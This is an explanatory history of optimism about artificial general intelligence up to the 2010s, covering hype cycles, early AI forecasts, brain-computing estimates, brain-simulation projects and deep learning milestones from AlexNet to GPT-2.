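# Optimism about artificial general intelligence in the 2010s: what drove it and how it affected public concern

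## General AI, hype cycles and the booms before 2010

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, not only one kind of task such as playing chess or reading postcodes. During the 2010s, the expectation of AGI in the near future spread from a few small research groups to large companies, governments and newspapers, though nobody had built it by the end of the decade. The founders of AI research had held the same expectation in the 1950s and 1960s, but most of them gave it up in the 1970s, and their successors long found the subject embarrassing.

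### Terms

The idea of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that a book he was editing in the early 2000s had the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" instead. Goertzel found out some years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase. People still disagree about what it covers. Pei Wang (2007), in the online guide *Artificial General Intelligence*, collects several definitions, from a system that can solve every problem humans can solve to one that can try to solve any problem it can represent. Most people define it by comparison with human abilities.

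Survey researchers tend to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or human-level AI, and their definitions vary. AI Impacts, a project that collects these surveys, groups them under "human-level AI (or a similar concept)". In *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked about several milestones, including the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Other teams asked about human-level intelligence directly, so the dates from these surveys don't all refer to the same achievement. These estimates are called timelines, and someone with a short timeline expects such AI soon.

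Superintelligence, a further step, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that it might follow quickly, because a machine skilled enough at design could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called this an intelligence explosion.

A person can be optimistic about general AI in two ways, by thinking that it is near or by thinking that its effects will be good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had the first kind of optimism and little of the second. He thought machines smarter than people were close enough to prepare for, and he prepared for disaster. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's argument and gives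 the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Many people were unsure whether the effects would be good or bad. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled a small, self-selected group. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, and respondents often put substantial probability on both a very good outcome and a very bad one.

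Hype means promises about a technology that go beyond the evidence available when they are made. A promise can therefore be hype even if it comes true decades later. An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for AI and interest in it that follows unmet promises.

### The hype cycle and its critics

Most people who describe the history of AI as a series of booms and winters have the Gartner hype cycle in mind. Gartner, a consulting firm, introduced this curve in 1995 to help companies decide when to buy a new technology. The curve plots a technology's visibility against its maturity, and *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) explains its five phases.

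1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough, public demonstration or press release attracts publicity, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: the press speculates, start-ups multiply, and almost nobody uses the product yet.
3. Trough of disillusionment: early products fail in public, reporters lose interest, and suppliers merge or close.
4. Slope of enlightenment: the companies that kept experimenting learn what the technology is good for.
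5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream use begins, typically once about 30 percent of the intended users have adopted it.

A normal technology takes five to eight years to get through the hype cycle. Linden and Fenn attribute the first peak to "vacuous hype" in the media and the later rise to real performance and adoption.

The hype cycle describes very well how a craze feels, but it does badly as a law of technological change. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and gloom to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the records did not fit the model well.

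The model is also easy to fit after the fact. Linden and Fenn allow for "fast-track" technologies that skip the peak and the trough, "ghosts" that linger in the trough, technologies that go extinct before the plateau, and "phoenixes" that keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. It is hard to think of a history that would count against a model with this many exceptions. Gartner's analysts also place technologies on the early part of the curve by consensus, based more on the amount of hype than on maturity, so saying that a heavily hyped technology has reached the peak is nearly circular. Linden and Fenn classed AI as a phoenix, which describes its past fairly but gives no way to tell whether its next rise will end like the others.

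AGI also fits the hype cycle poorly because its promises are hard to check. A company that buys a headset can tell within a year if it is a disappointment. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation at some unspecified later date, which nobody can check in the present and which can therefore hold attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype. Belsunces Gonçalves writes as a critic of the AGI companies, and a promise that is hard to check may still be true. But the difficulty of checking helps explain why a missed date so seldom settles the argument about AGI.

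In *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, a thesis based on historical documents and interviews with British specialists, Galanos concludes that hype moves from one social group to another instead of fading away. Gartner's curve, by contrast, shows expectations falling after a boom. Researchers may rebrand their methods, or people with no technical role in the field may take up the hype. This makes booms harder to date, since the number of grants or newspaper articles can fall while the same hopes grow stronger among people those counts don't cover.

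### The first boom, 1956 to 1973

A common argument against short timelines is that AI researchers have always overpromised, so the current ones must be too. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined that argument for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, by reading several histories of the field and tracing many of the famous predictions to their original sources. He places the peak of the hype between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that is usually treated as the start of the field, and 1973.

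Many AI pioneers were optimistic in the 1950s and 1960s. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that machines would "in a visible future" handle problems as varied as those the human mind handles. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to set off an explosion in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, plus or minus ten years. This confidence came partly from chess. Several of the pioneers believed that great chess relied on the same principles as intelligent behaviour in general, so solving chess would be most of the way to solving intelligence.

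Muehlhauser also found that writers commonly exaggerate the hype of the period, and two of their favourite quotations are unreliable evidence of it. One is Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would within twenty years be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the surrounding passage, Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was forecasting human-level AI.

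This correction is useful but may go too far. People would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do every job, so Simon's claim about capability is largely unaffected. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes other lines of Simon's from 1960 that are at least as bold, including a forecast that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

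The other quotation is more doubtful. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a good deal of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and wrote that a robot could explore the Moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky recalled that he had actually agreed with John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent machine was four to four hundred years away, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981. Minsky's 1967 statement is genuine and optimistic, but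 the three-to-eight-year forecast is unreliable.

Not everyone shared this optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer might eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked whether he would live long enough to collect. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique in 1965 that Muehlhauser, who had expected to dislike it, judged largely correct. In a 1972 survey, near the end of the boom, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. The largest group, 42 percent, expected it to take more than 50 years, while 32 percent said between 20 and 50 years and 27 percent said within 20 years.

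Histories of AI often date a first winter from 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for the British government's research council and DARPA, the US defence research agency, was cutting back. Haigh disputes that there was a winter then. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, and the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories whose members later wrote the memoirs. On Muehlhauser's reading, researchers did become more guarded in what they said, and after about 1973 few discussed human-level AI as something for the coming decades. A search for published individual forecasts found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

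### The second boom and the real winter

Money and excitement returned in the early 1980s for a more modest product, the expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow kind of decision. The best-known one configured orders for the computer maker DEC. It started with 480 rules and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

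Muehlhauser tentatively concludes that this boom was mostly about useful narrow software and hardly about human-level AI. One exception was Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which aimed to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated that writing it down would take 2,000 person-years. But most buyers wanted help with orders, loans and repairs. Few people had been forecasting general AI, so the bust that followed is weak evidence about such forecasts.

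Some researchers anticipated the bust. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at the field's main American conference, the transcript of which was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military and Japanese programmes collapse, every start-up fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects, though he thought it unlikely. The science journalist Mitchell Waldrop, who had just spent several days discussing AI with members of the public, told the panel that he had found exaggerated fears alongside the exaggerated hopes, and he thought the fears were just as strong. He said people worried about surveillance, losing their jobs, and becoming cogs in a machine, but he did not mention fears of a takeover by superintelligent machines.

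Much of McDermott's worst case then happened. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the software meant to replace experts. DEC had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989, which few firms could afford. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes the next two decades as the real AI winter. By 2010, references to artificial intelligence in English-language books were less than a third as common as at their peak in the 1980s, and still falling.

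The work continued under other names, which broadly fits Galanos's account. Haigh notes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that software firms sold rule-based systems as "business logic" in the 1990s, while the researchers who kept working on neural networks mostly called their subject machine learning. But the original ambition was gone. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence.

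### Where things stood in 2009

A few people still discussed general AI, mostly with one another. Calls for a return to general-purpose systems reappeared between about 2004 and 2007, and about 40 researchers attended a workshop on AGI in 2006. Because the mainstream did not share their view, they started their own conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Wang, who took part, describes human-level AI in these years as less taboo than before but still far from popular. Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 attendees at the 2009 conference, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the attendees' median date for a 50% chance of AI passing a Turing test as 2040. Because the respondents were all attending an AGI conference, this figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

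Over the same winter, leading mainstream researchers reached a calmer view on a panel about the long-term future of AI, convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body in the United States. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported the panel's conclusions that August. The members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, in which people could no longer direct or stop powerful AI systems. They suggested that the profession explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman later recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and that the panel had found them alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. He added that five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers felt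 differently, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

Computers had become much faster in the meantime, and researchers had found better ways to use them. Did the new optimism come from hardware milestones or research breakthroughs? And did expecting general AI soon make people worry more about it? Waldrop found high hopes and strong fears in the same room in 1984, but he could not tell whether one had caused the other.

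## The argument that computers were reaching the power of the brain

Moravec and Waltz had based their forecasts on a hardware calculation that people were still using when the 2010s began. It involved estimating how many operations the brain performs per second and how quickly computers were getting faster, then working out the year in which computers would match the brain's speed.

### From synapses to a date

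The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave one of the simplest versions in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a 1992 column for *Library Journal*. He took the brain to have about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, which makes 100 trillion connections (synapses), all working at once. He allowed each connection 200 calculations per second:

100 trillion connections × 200 calculations per second = 20,000 trillion calculations per second

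A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point calculations per second. If each calculation Kurzweil attributed to the brain counts as one floating-point calculation, the brain runs at 20 petaflops.

Kurzweil based his date on a specialised neural computer made by Ricoh, which handled 128 million connections per second and was therefore about 150 million times too slow to match the brain. He assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, so that power would quadruple in that time and grow a thousandfold in seven and a half years. At that rate the gap closes in about 20 years, and he concluded that a personal neural computer would match the brain in 2012. If power only doubles every 18 months, the gap takes about 41 years to close and the date moves to 2033.

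Kurzweil later lowered the target to 10 petaflops, half the original figure, according to *How Powerful Would a Genuinely Thinking Computer Have to Be?* (Elhefnawy, 2022).

Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, a part of the nervous system that researchers understand fairly well and whose job is similar to what robot-vision programs do. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina makes a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second, the equivalent of 0.1 petaflops. He checked this figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the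 world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue worked at about a thirtieth of that speed when playing chess, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This check is weak because the only reason to pick a thirtieth is that it makes the numbers agree.

Kurzweil's original estimate and Moravec's differ by a factor of 200, but this makes surprisingly little difference to the date. Moravec put the doubling time of computer power at two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so an error of a factor of ten moves the date by about 6.6, 5 or 3.3 years, depending on which rate continues. At 18 months per doubling, the dates implied by the two estimates are less than 12 years apart.

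The most careful estimate came after the decade ended, in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and compared several methods, including Moravec's scaling-up from the retina and a more detailed version of Kurzweil's count of synapses. He found figures from 0.01 to 100 petaflops plausible. He thought 1 petaflop was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that matching the brain would take more than a million petaflops. The table shows how far each figure would move a forecast based on 10 petaflops if computer power doubles every 18 months.

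| Estimate | Petaflops | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, bottom of plausible range | 0.01 | 15 years earlier |
| Moravec, 1998 | 0.1 | 10 years earlier |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 1 | 5 years earlier |
| Kurzweil, later figure | 10 | none |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 20 | 1.5 years later |
| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | 100 | 5 years later |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 1,000,000 | 25 years later |

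Carlsmith's plausible range alone covers 20 years. He warned that these were back-of-the-envelope calculations and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter. Elhefnawy mentions a group of theorists who think the brain's real work happens at the quantum level, inside the neurons. Their estimate is about a trillion times Kurzweil's, far above those in the table, though no experiment supports them.

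### The K computer

A machine reached Kurzweil's lower figure almost on schedule. In November 2011 the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the manufacturer Fujitsu announced that their K computer had run at 10.51 petaflops on Linpack, the standard speed test for supercomputers. RIKEN's *K computer Achieves Goal of 10 Petaflops* (2011) lists 88,128 processors. TOP500's *November 2011* (2011), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, describes it as the first to pass 10 petaflops. "K" stands for *kei*, the Japanese word for ten thousand trillion, which is exactly Kurzweil's number. This seems to be a coincidence, because the name refers to the engineers' performance goal (TOP500, 2011).

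By Moravec's estimate, K had the power of a hundred brains, but neither man had forecast that such a machine would think. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade, but that nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He expected AI researchers to wait until they could buy computing power equal to a brain's for about $1,000, which he thought would happen in the 2020s. He allowed more time for the rest of the work, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that machines of that power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

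Kurzweil's date of 2012 was also for a personal computer, and his prediction failed. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted that $1,000 of computing would match the brain in about twenty years. He said that many observers accepted this hardware forecast, and that the controversy was over whether anyone would have the software.

### Simulated brains

If computers were approaching the power of the brain, the obvious next step was to simulate a brain on one. In November 2009 a team from IBM and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by IBM's Dharmendra Modha, announced a simulation of 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat has in its cortex. The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputing. The laboratory's press release, Vu's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (2009), called the simulation "near real-time"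 and a significant step towards a computer with the brain's abilities for perception, action and cognition. But Modha's own announcement said that it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. Vu also wrote that a simulation the size of the human cortex would need more than 1,000 petaflops to run in real time, a hundred times Kurzweil's figure.

Modha's claim was about scale, and he kept correcting journalists who thought he had built a cat's brain, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) described a "cat-sized" cortex in the text but omitted that qualification from its title.

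The neuroscientist Henry Markram ran the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne, which had started in 2005 as a partnership with IBM. He sent IBM's chief technology officer an angry letter of protest and copied reporters. He called the simulation "a hoax and a PR stunt", as reported in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009). He objected that Modha's neurons were mere points, with no branches and no detailed ion channels (the molecules that carry a neuron's electrical signals). Modha had conceded before the announcement that his system did not match a cat's brain in function.

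"Hoax" was unfair, since IEEE Spectrum's experts thought that running a simulation across 147,456 processors was a real feat of computer science. But they pointed out that nobody had yet simulated a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung made the same complaint about Markram's own work. Markram's model neurons were much more realistic than Modha's, but he too had no way to judge whether he was succeeding. Nobody had mapped the wiring of the cortex, so Markram's team connected the model neurons largely at random.

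Seung's best example is the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons whose connections biologists have long known. Computing power was plainly not the obstacle to simulating its whole nervous system, since any laptop could handle the arithmetic. But nobody had come close, because nobody had good models of the worm's individual neurons or knew which of its synapses excite and which inhibit.

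The simulations kept growing anyway. Modha (2012) reported one with 65 billion neurons, not far short of the number in a human brain, but it had only 16 trillion synapses and ran 388 times slower than real time. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used nearly all of the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) described this as 1 percent of the brain's network. According to OIST, the Okinawa institute that took part, the simulation beat the previous record by 6 percent in neurons and 16 percent in synapses. K took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. The team had wired the neurons at random, and RIKEN said the aim was to test the software and the machine, and that it expected no new insight into the brain.

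As this result shows, whether a computer matches the brain depends heavily on what people mean by matching. A machine with Kurzweil's 10 petaflops had simulated a hundredth of a brain at 1/2,400 of its natural speed. Scaling that up, simulating a whole brain in real time would take 240,000 K computers, or about 2.5 million petaflops, which would be another 27 years away if computing power doubled every 18 months. This estimate is crude because, as Carlsmith notes, arithmetic speed is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. Markus Diesmann, who led the work, said that machines a hundred times faster would be able to simulate the whole brain, and that he hoped to see them within a decade. By the same scaling, such a machine would still need 40 minutes to simulate each second of brain activity.

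### The Human Brain Project

In a 2009 TED talk, Markram said that a supercomputer simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years, that it might be conscious, and that he would then send a hologram to talk to the audience. In January 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two scientific "flagships", each to receive about €1 billion over ten years.

In Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, the journalist Stefan Theil investigated how this happened. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, told him that politicians wanted to help European industry catch up in computing, and that Markram "told them exactly what they wanted to hear". The jury of 25 experts met in secret and included at least one neuroscientist, while the rest came from other fields. Ebell described meetings where someone asks the applicants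 to make their proposal sound more exciting, they promise more, and soon everyone repeats the promises, including the scientists. The project offered new medicines, faster computers and possibly intelligent robots. AGI was at most one of several attractions, so the award is better evidence of how much a government would pay for a simulated brain than of when its officials expected thinking machines.

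On 7 July 2014, less than a year into the project, 154 European neuroscientists protested to the European Commission, as Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reported that day. Their *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) objected to the project's narrow approach and its management. The latest plan had removed a neuroscience subproject, along with 18 laboratories. The signatories asked for a transparent review and pledged to boycott the project's partner schemes if the Commission refused. Theil counts more than 800 eventual signatures.

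The critics largely won. Markram started a mediation process, and all but two of the committee's 27 scientists agreed with the critics on almost every point. The mediators said the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" and lost scientific credibility as a result. They wanted power spread beyond a few leading scientists, and they told the directors to break the planned simulation into smaller pieces, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). In February 2015 the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee that Markram led, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reports. A 22-member board took over.

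The project then concentrated on data and software tools, which even its critics had supported. It ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain, but it had produced a detailed brain atlas, which the European Commission presents as a main result. It had received €607 million of the promised €1 billion, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

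### What speed could and could not predict

The most obvious objection to the hardware argument is that computers passed Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power without becoming generally intelligent. By November 2021 dozens of supercomputers were faster than the K computer had been, and the fastest, Fugaku, ran at 442 petaflops, more than forty times Kurzweil's figure.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone tried to run AI on these machines. As Elhefnawy points out, they were mostly used for climate models, physics simulations and code-breaking, and AI researchers rarely had access to them. Moravec had predicted this. He also argued that the field had missed its pioneers' predicted dates because researchers never got powerful enough computers. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, he said, but AI researchers shared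 shrinking budgets among more and more people, so the power available to any one program stayed at about a million instructions per second.

Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware held up well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls an early estimate that a $10,000 computer would perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Carlsmith notes that in 2020 a graphics chip at about that price could perform ten times as many, which matches Moravec's later estimate for the whole brain. Such chips do many calculations in parallel, and AI researchers had been using them for most of the decade. So by 2020, at least on Moravec's estimate, limited access to powerful computers could no longer explain much of the continued absence of AGI.

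Researchers lacked a method for turning computing speed into intelligence. Kurzweil had written in 1992 that raw speed would not automatically produce human-level intelligence, that the organisation of the system mattered at least as much, and that a human brain needs a couple of decades of learning to become useful. A machine that ran at the speed of the brain and learned no more efficiently than a person would need those decades too. Carlsmith gives the modern version of this point. One well-known image-recognition program needs about 10 billion calculations to classify a picture, but training it took about a billion times as many. The brain's speed is therefore some guide to how much computation it takes to run a finished mind, but very little guide to how much it takes to produce one.

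Dettmers, a researcher in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), made two further objections in 2015. The first was that Kurzweil's estimate treats a neuron as something that either fires or does not, while experiments had shown that its branches also process information, so the true figure must be much higher. The second was that brain simulations are poor evidence about AI, because researchers can check whether the simulated signals resemble real ones but cannot tell what the signals mean. A simulated visual system that recognised objects in photographs would be better evidence. The second objection is harder to answer than the first, which mostly delays the predicted date, by about five years for each factor of ten. Dettmers nevertheless thought the error in Kurzweil's estimate was large enough to rule out a technological singularity, the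 runaway growth of machine intelligence, this century.

Defenders of the hardware argument can fairly reply that neither Kurzweil nor Moravec meant to copy the brain neuron by neuron. Moravec said that his figure was probably too low for that, and that it applied to efficient programs that do the same job as whole groups of neurons. But the argument's main attraction was that a faithful copy would spare researchers from having to understand intelligence, and such a copy would need far more than 10 petaflops. Writing the more efficient programs requires knowing what the groups of neurons compute, and nobody can predict from trends in chip speeds when researchers will find that out.

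The more modest defence is that hardware is necessary, so it sets the earliest possible date even if it cannot set the actual one. The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* adds that if someone discovers the missing method when the power to run a human-level mind is already cheap and plentiful, the change could be abrupt. This is a good reason to track hardware, but it doesn't make the brain's speed a lower limit. Some minimum amount of computing must be needed, but nobody knows what it is. Carlsmith stresses that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so his figures indicate how much computing would be enough, and much less might do.

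There is no evidence that expectations of AGI jumped when K passed 10 petaflops, or when any of the simulations set a record. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same group of people before and after. The surveys of 2009 and 2011 asked different groups different questions, so comparing them would not reveal a jump. A jump also seems unlikely, because people who trusted the trend already expected a machine like K at about that time, and people who thought software was the problem had no reason to change their expectations.

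## How much of the decade's progress came from hardware and how much from research

Other machine-learning researchers shared Bart Selman's view that AI research had sped up. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, in which 67 percent thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and 10 percent thought it had been faster in the first half.

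The best-known results of those years came from deep learning. Each combined a method, data to learn from, and compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. The mix varied a lot between results.

### Five results, 2012 to 2019

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and the judges counted an error if none was right. The Toronto network, later known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

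Most of the method was old. Kunihiko Fukushima had designed a network with a similar layout around 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained one to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. Krizhevsky's team added some recent improvements. They used a simpler rule for how strongly an artificial neuron responds, which made a small test network learn six times as fast. They also switched off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, which kept the network from just memorising its examples. The data was newer, consisting of 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection that Fei-Fei Li's group had first published in 2009. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) made for video games.

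Two GTX 580 gaming cards were much slower than the K computer. TechPowerUp, a database of graphics cards, lists the GTX 580 at 1.581 teraflops (trillion calculations per second), so two have a combined 3.162 teraflops. K had run at 10,510 teraflops.

10,510 ÷ 3.162 ≈ 3,300

K could have done six days of the cards' arithmetic in under three minutes. That comparison uses K's speed with 64-bit numbers (double precision), which the supercomputer test requires, and the cards' speed with 32-bit numbers (single precision), which were all AlexNet needed. At double precision the GTX 580 reaches only 0.198 teraflops, which makes K about 26,600 times as fast as the pair. The real gap was probably wider, because K's speed was measured and the cards' speeds are theoretical maximums.

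The K computer had no GPUs, unlike many other very large machines of the time, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2011). AlexNet therefore did not depend on K, the hardware milestone of the year before. It fits much better with Moravec's view that progress would come once AI researchers could afford powerful computers of their own. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton similarly concluded in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that "our results can be improved simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

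DeepMind's Atari player owed much less to hardware. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) described a program that learned seven video games from the screen's pixels and the score. It beat earlier programs at six of them and an expert human player at three. By 2015 an improved version had learned 49 games and reached more than 75 percent of a professional tester's score at 29 of them.

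The program is the clearest case of a famous result that came from research rather than more computing power. It used Q-learning, a method from 1989. For each possible action, it estimates how many points the player will go on to win. After each move, it shifts that estimate towards the points just won plus its estimate for the best next move. Earlier attempts to do this with neural networks had often been unstable. DeepMind's team used an idea from the early 1990s, storing past moves and training the network on random samples of them so that it did not learn only from the most recent ones. The program generated its own data by playing, about 38 days' worth for each game in the 2015 version. Training the 2013 version took roughly a two-hundredth of the compute that AlexNet had needed, by a later estimate from OpenAI, an American AI laboratory.

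AlphaGo needed a lot of hardware and a lot of research. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how it combined two neural networks with a search procedure from 2006. One network suggested promising moves, the other estimated who was winning, and the search procedure used both to decide which lines of play to examine. The first network learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing against itself. The version that beat the European champion in October 2015 ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. For the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, which AlphaGo won 4–1, DeepMind used 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks.

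Its successors needed less human knowledge and more compute for training. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. It needed only four TPUs during a game. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and it overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, after four hours of training. The four hours understate the computation involved, because 5,000 TPUs were generating practice games at the time, and a single chip would have needed more than two years.

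In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a new method they had designed with GPUs in mind. Most language programs at the time were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Each step has to wait for the one before, so much of a GPU's ability to do many calculations at once goes unused. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) gave this as a reason for dropping recurrence. They relied instead on attention, a technique that other researchers had added to recurrent networks in 2014.

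In a transformer, every word has three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies each word's query by every word's key to score how relevant the words are to one another. It turns these scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the values. During training, it does this for all the words in a sentence at once, as a few large multiplications of the kind GPUs do best. The team trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs, using standard public collections of translated sentences. The model beat the best previous English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations.

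OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had the least new method of the five. It was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI called it a direct scale-up of the previous year's GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that GPT-2 set records on seven of eight tests of word prediction without any training on the tests' own material. It could also summarise and translate a little, though not well, without having been trained specifically to do either. That made it look like a step towards generality in a way that a better Go player did not.

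### Chips, money and the growth of compute

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the same doubling time. If compute had kept pace with Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power about every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold.

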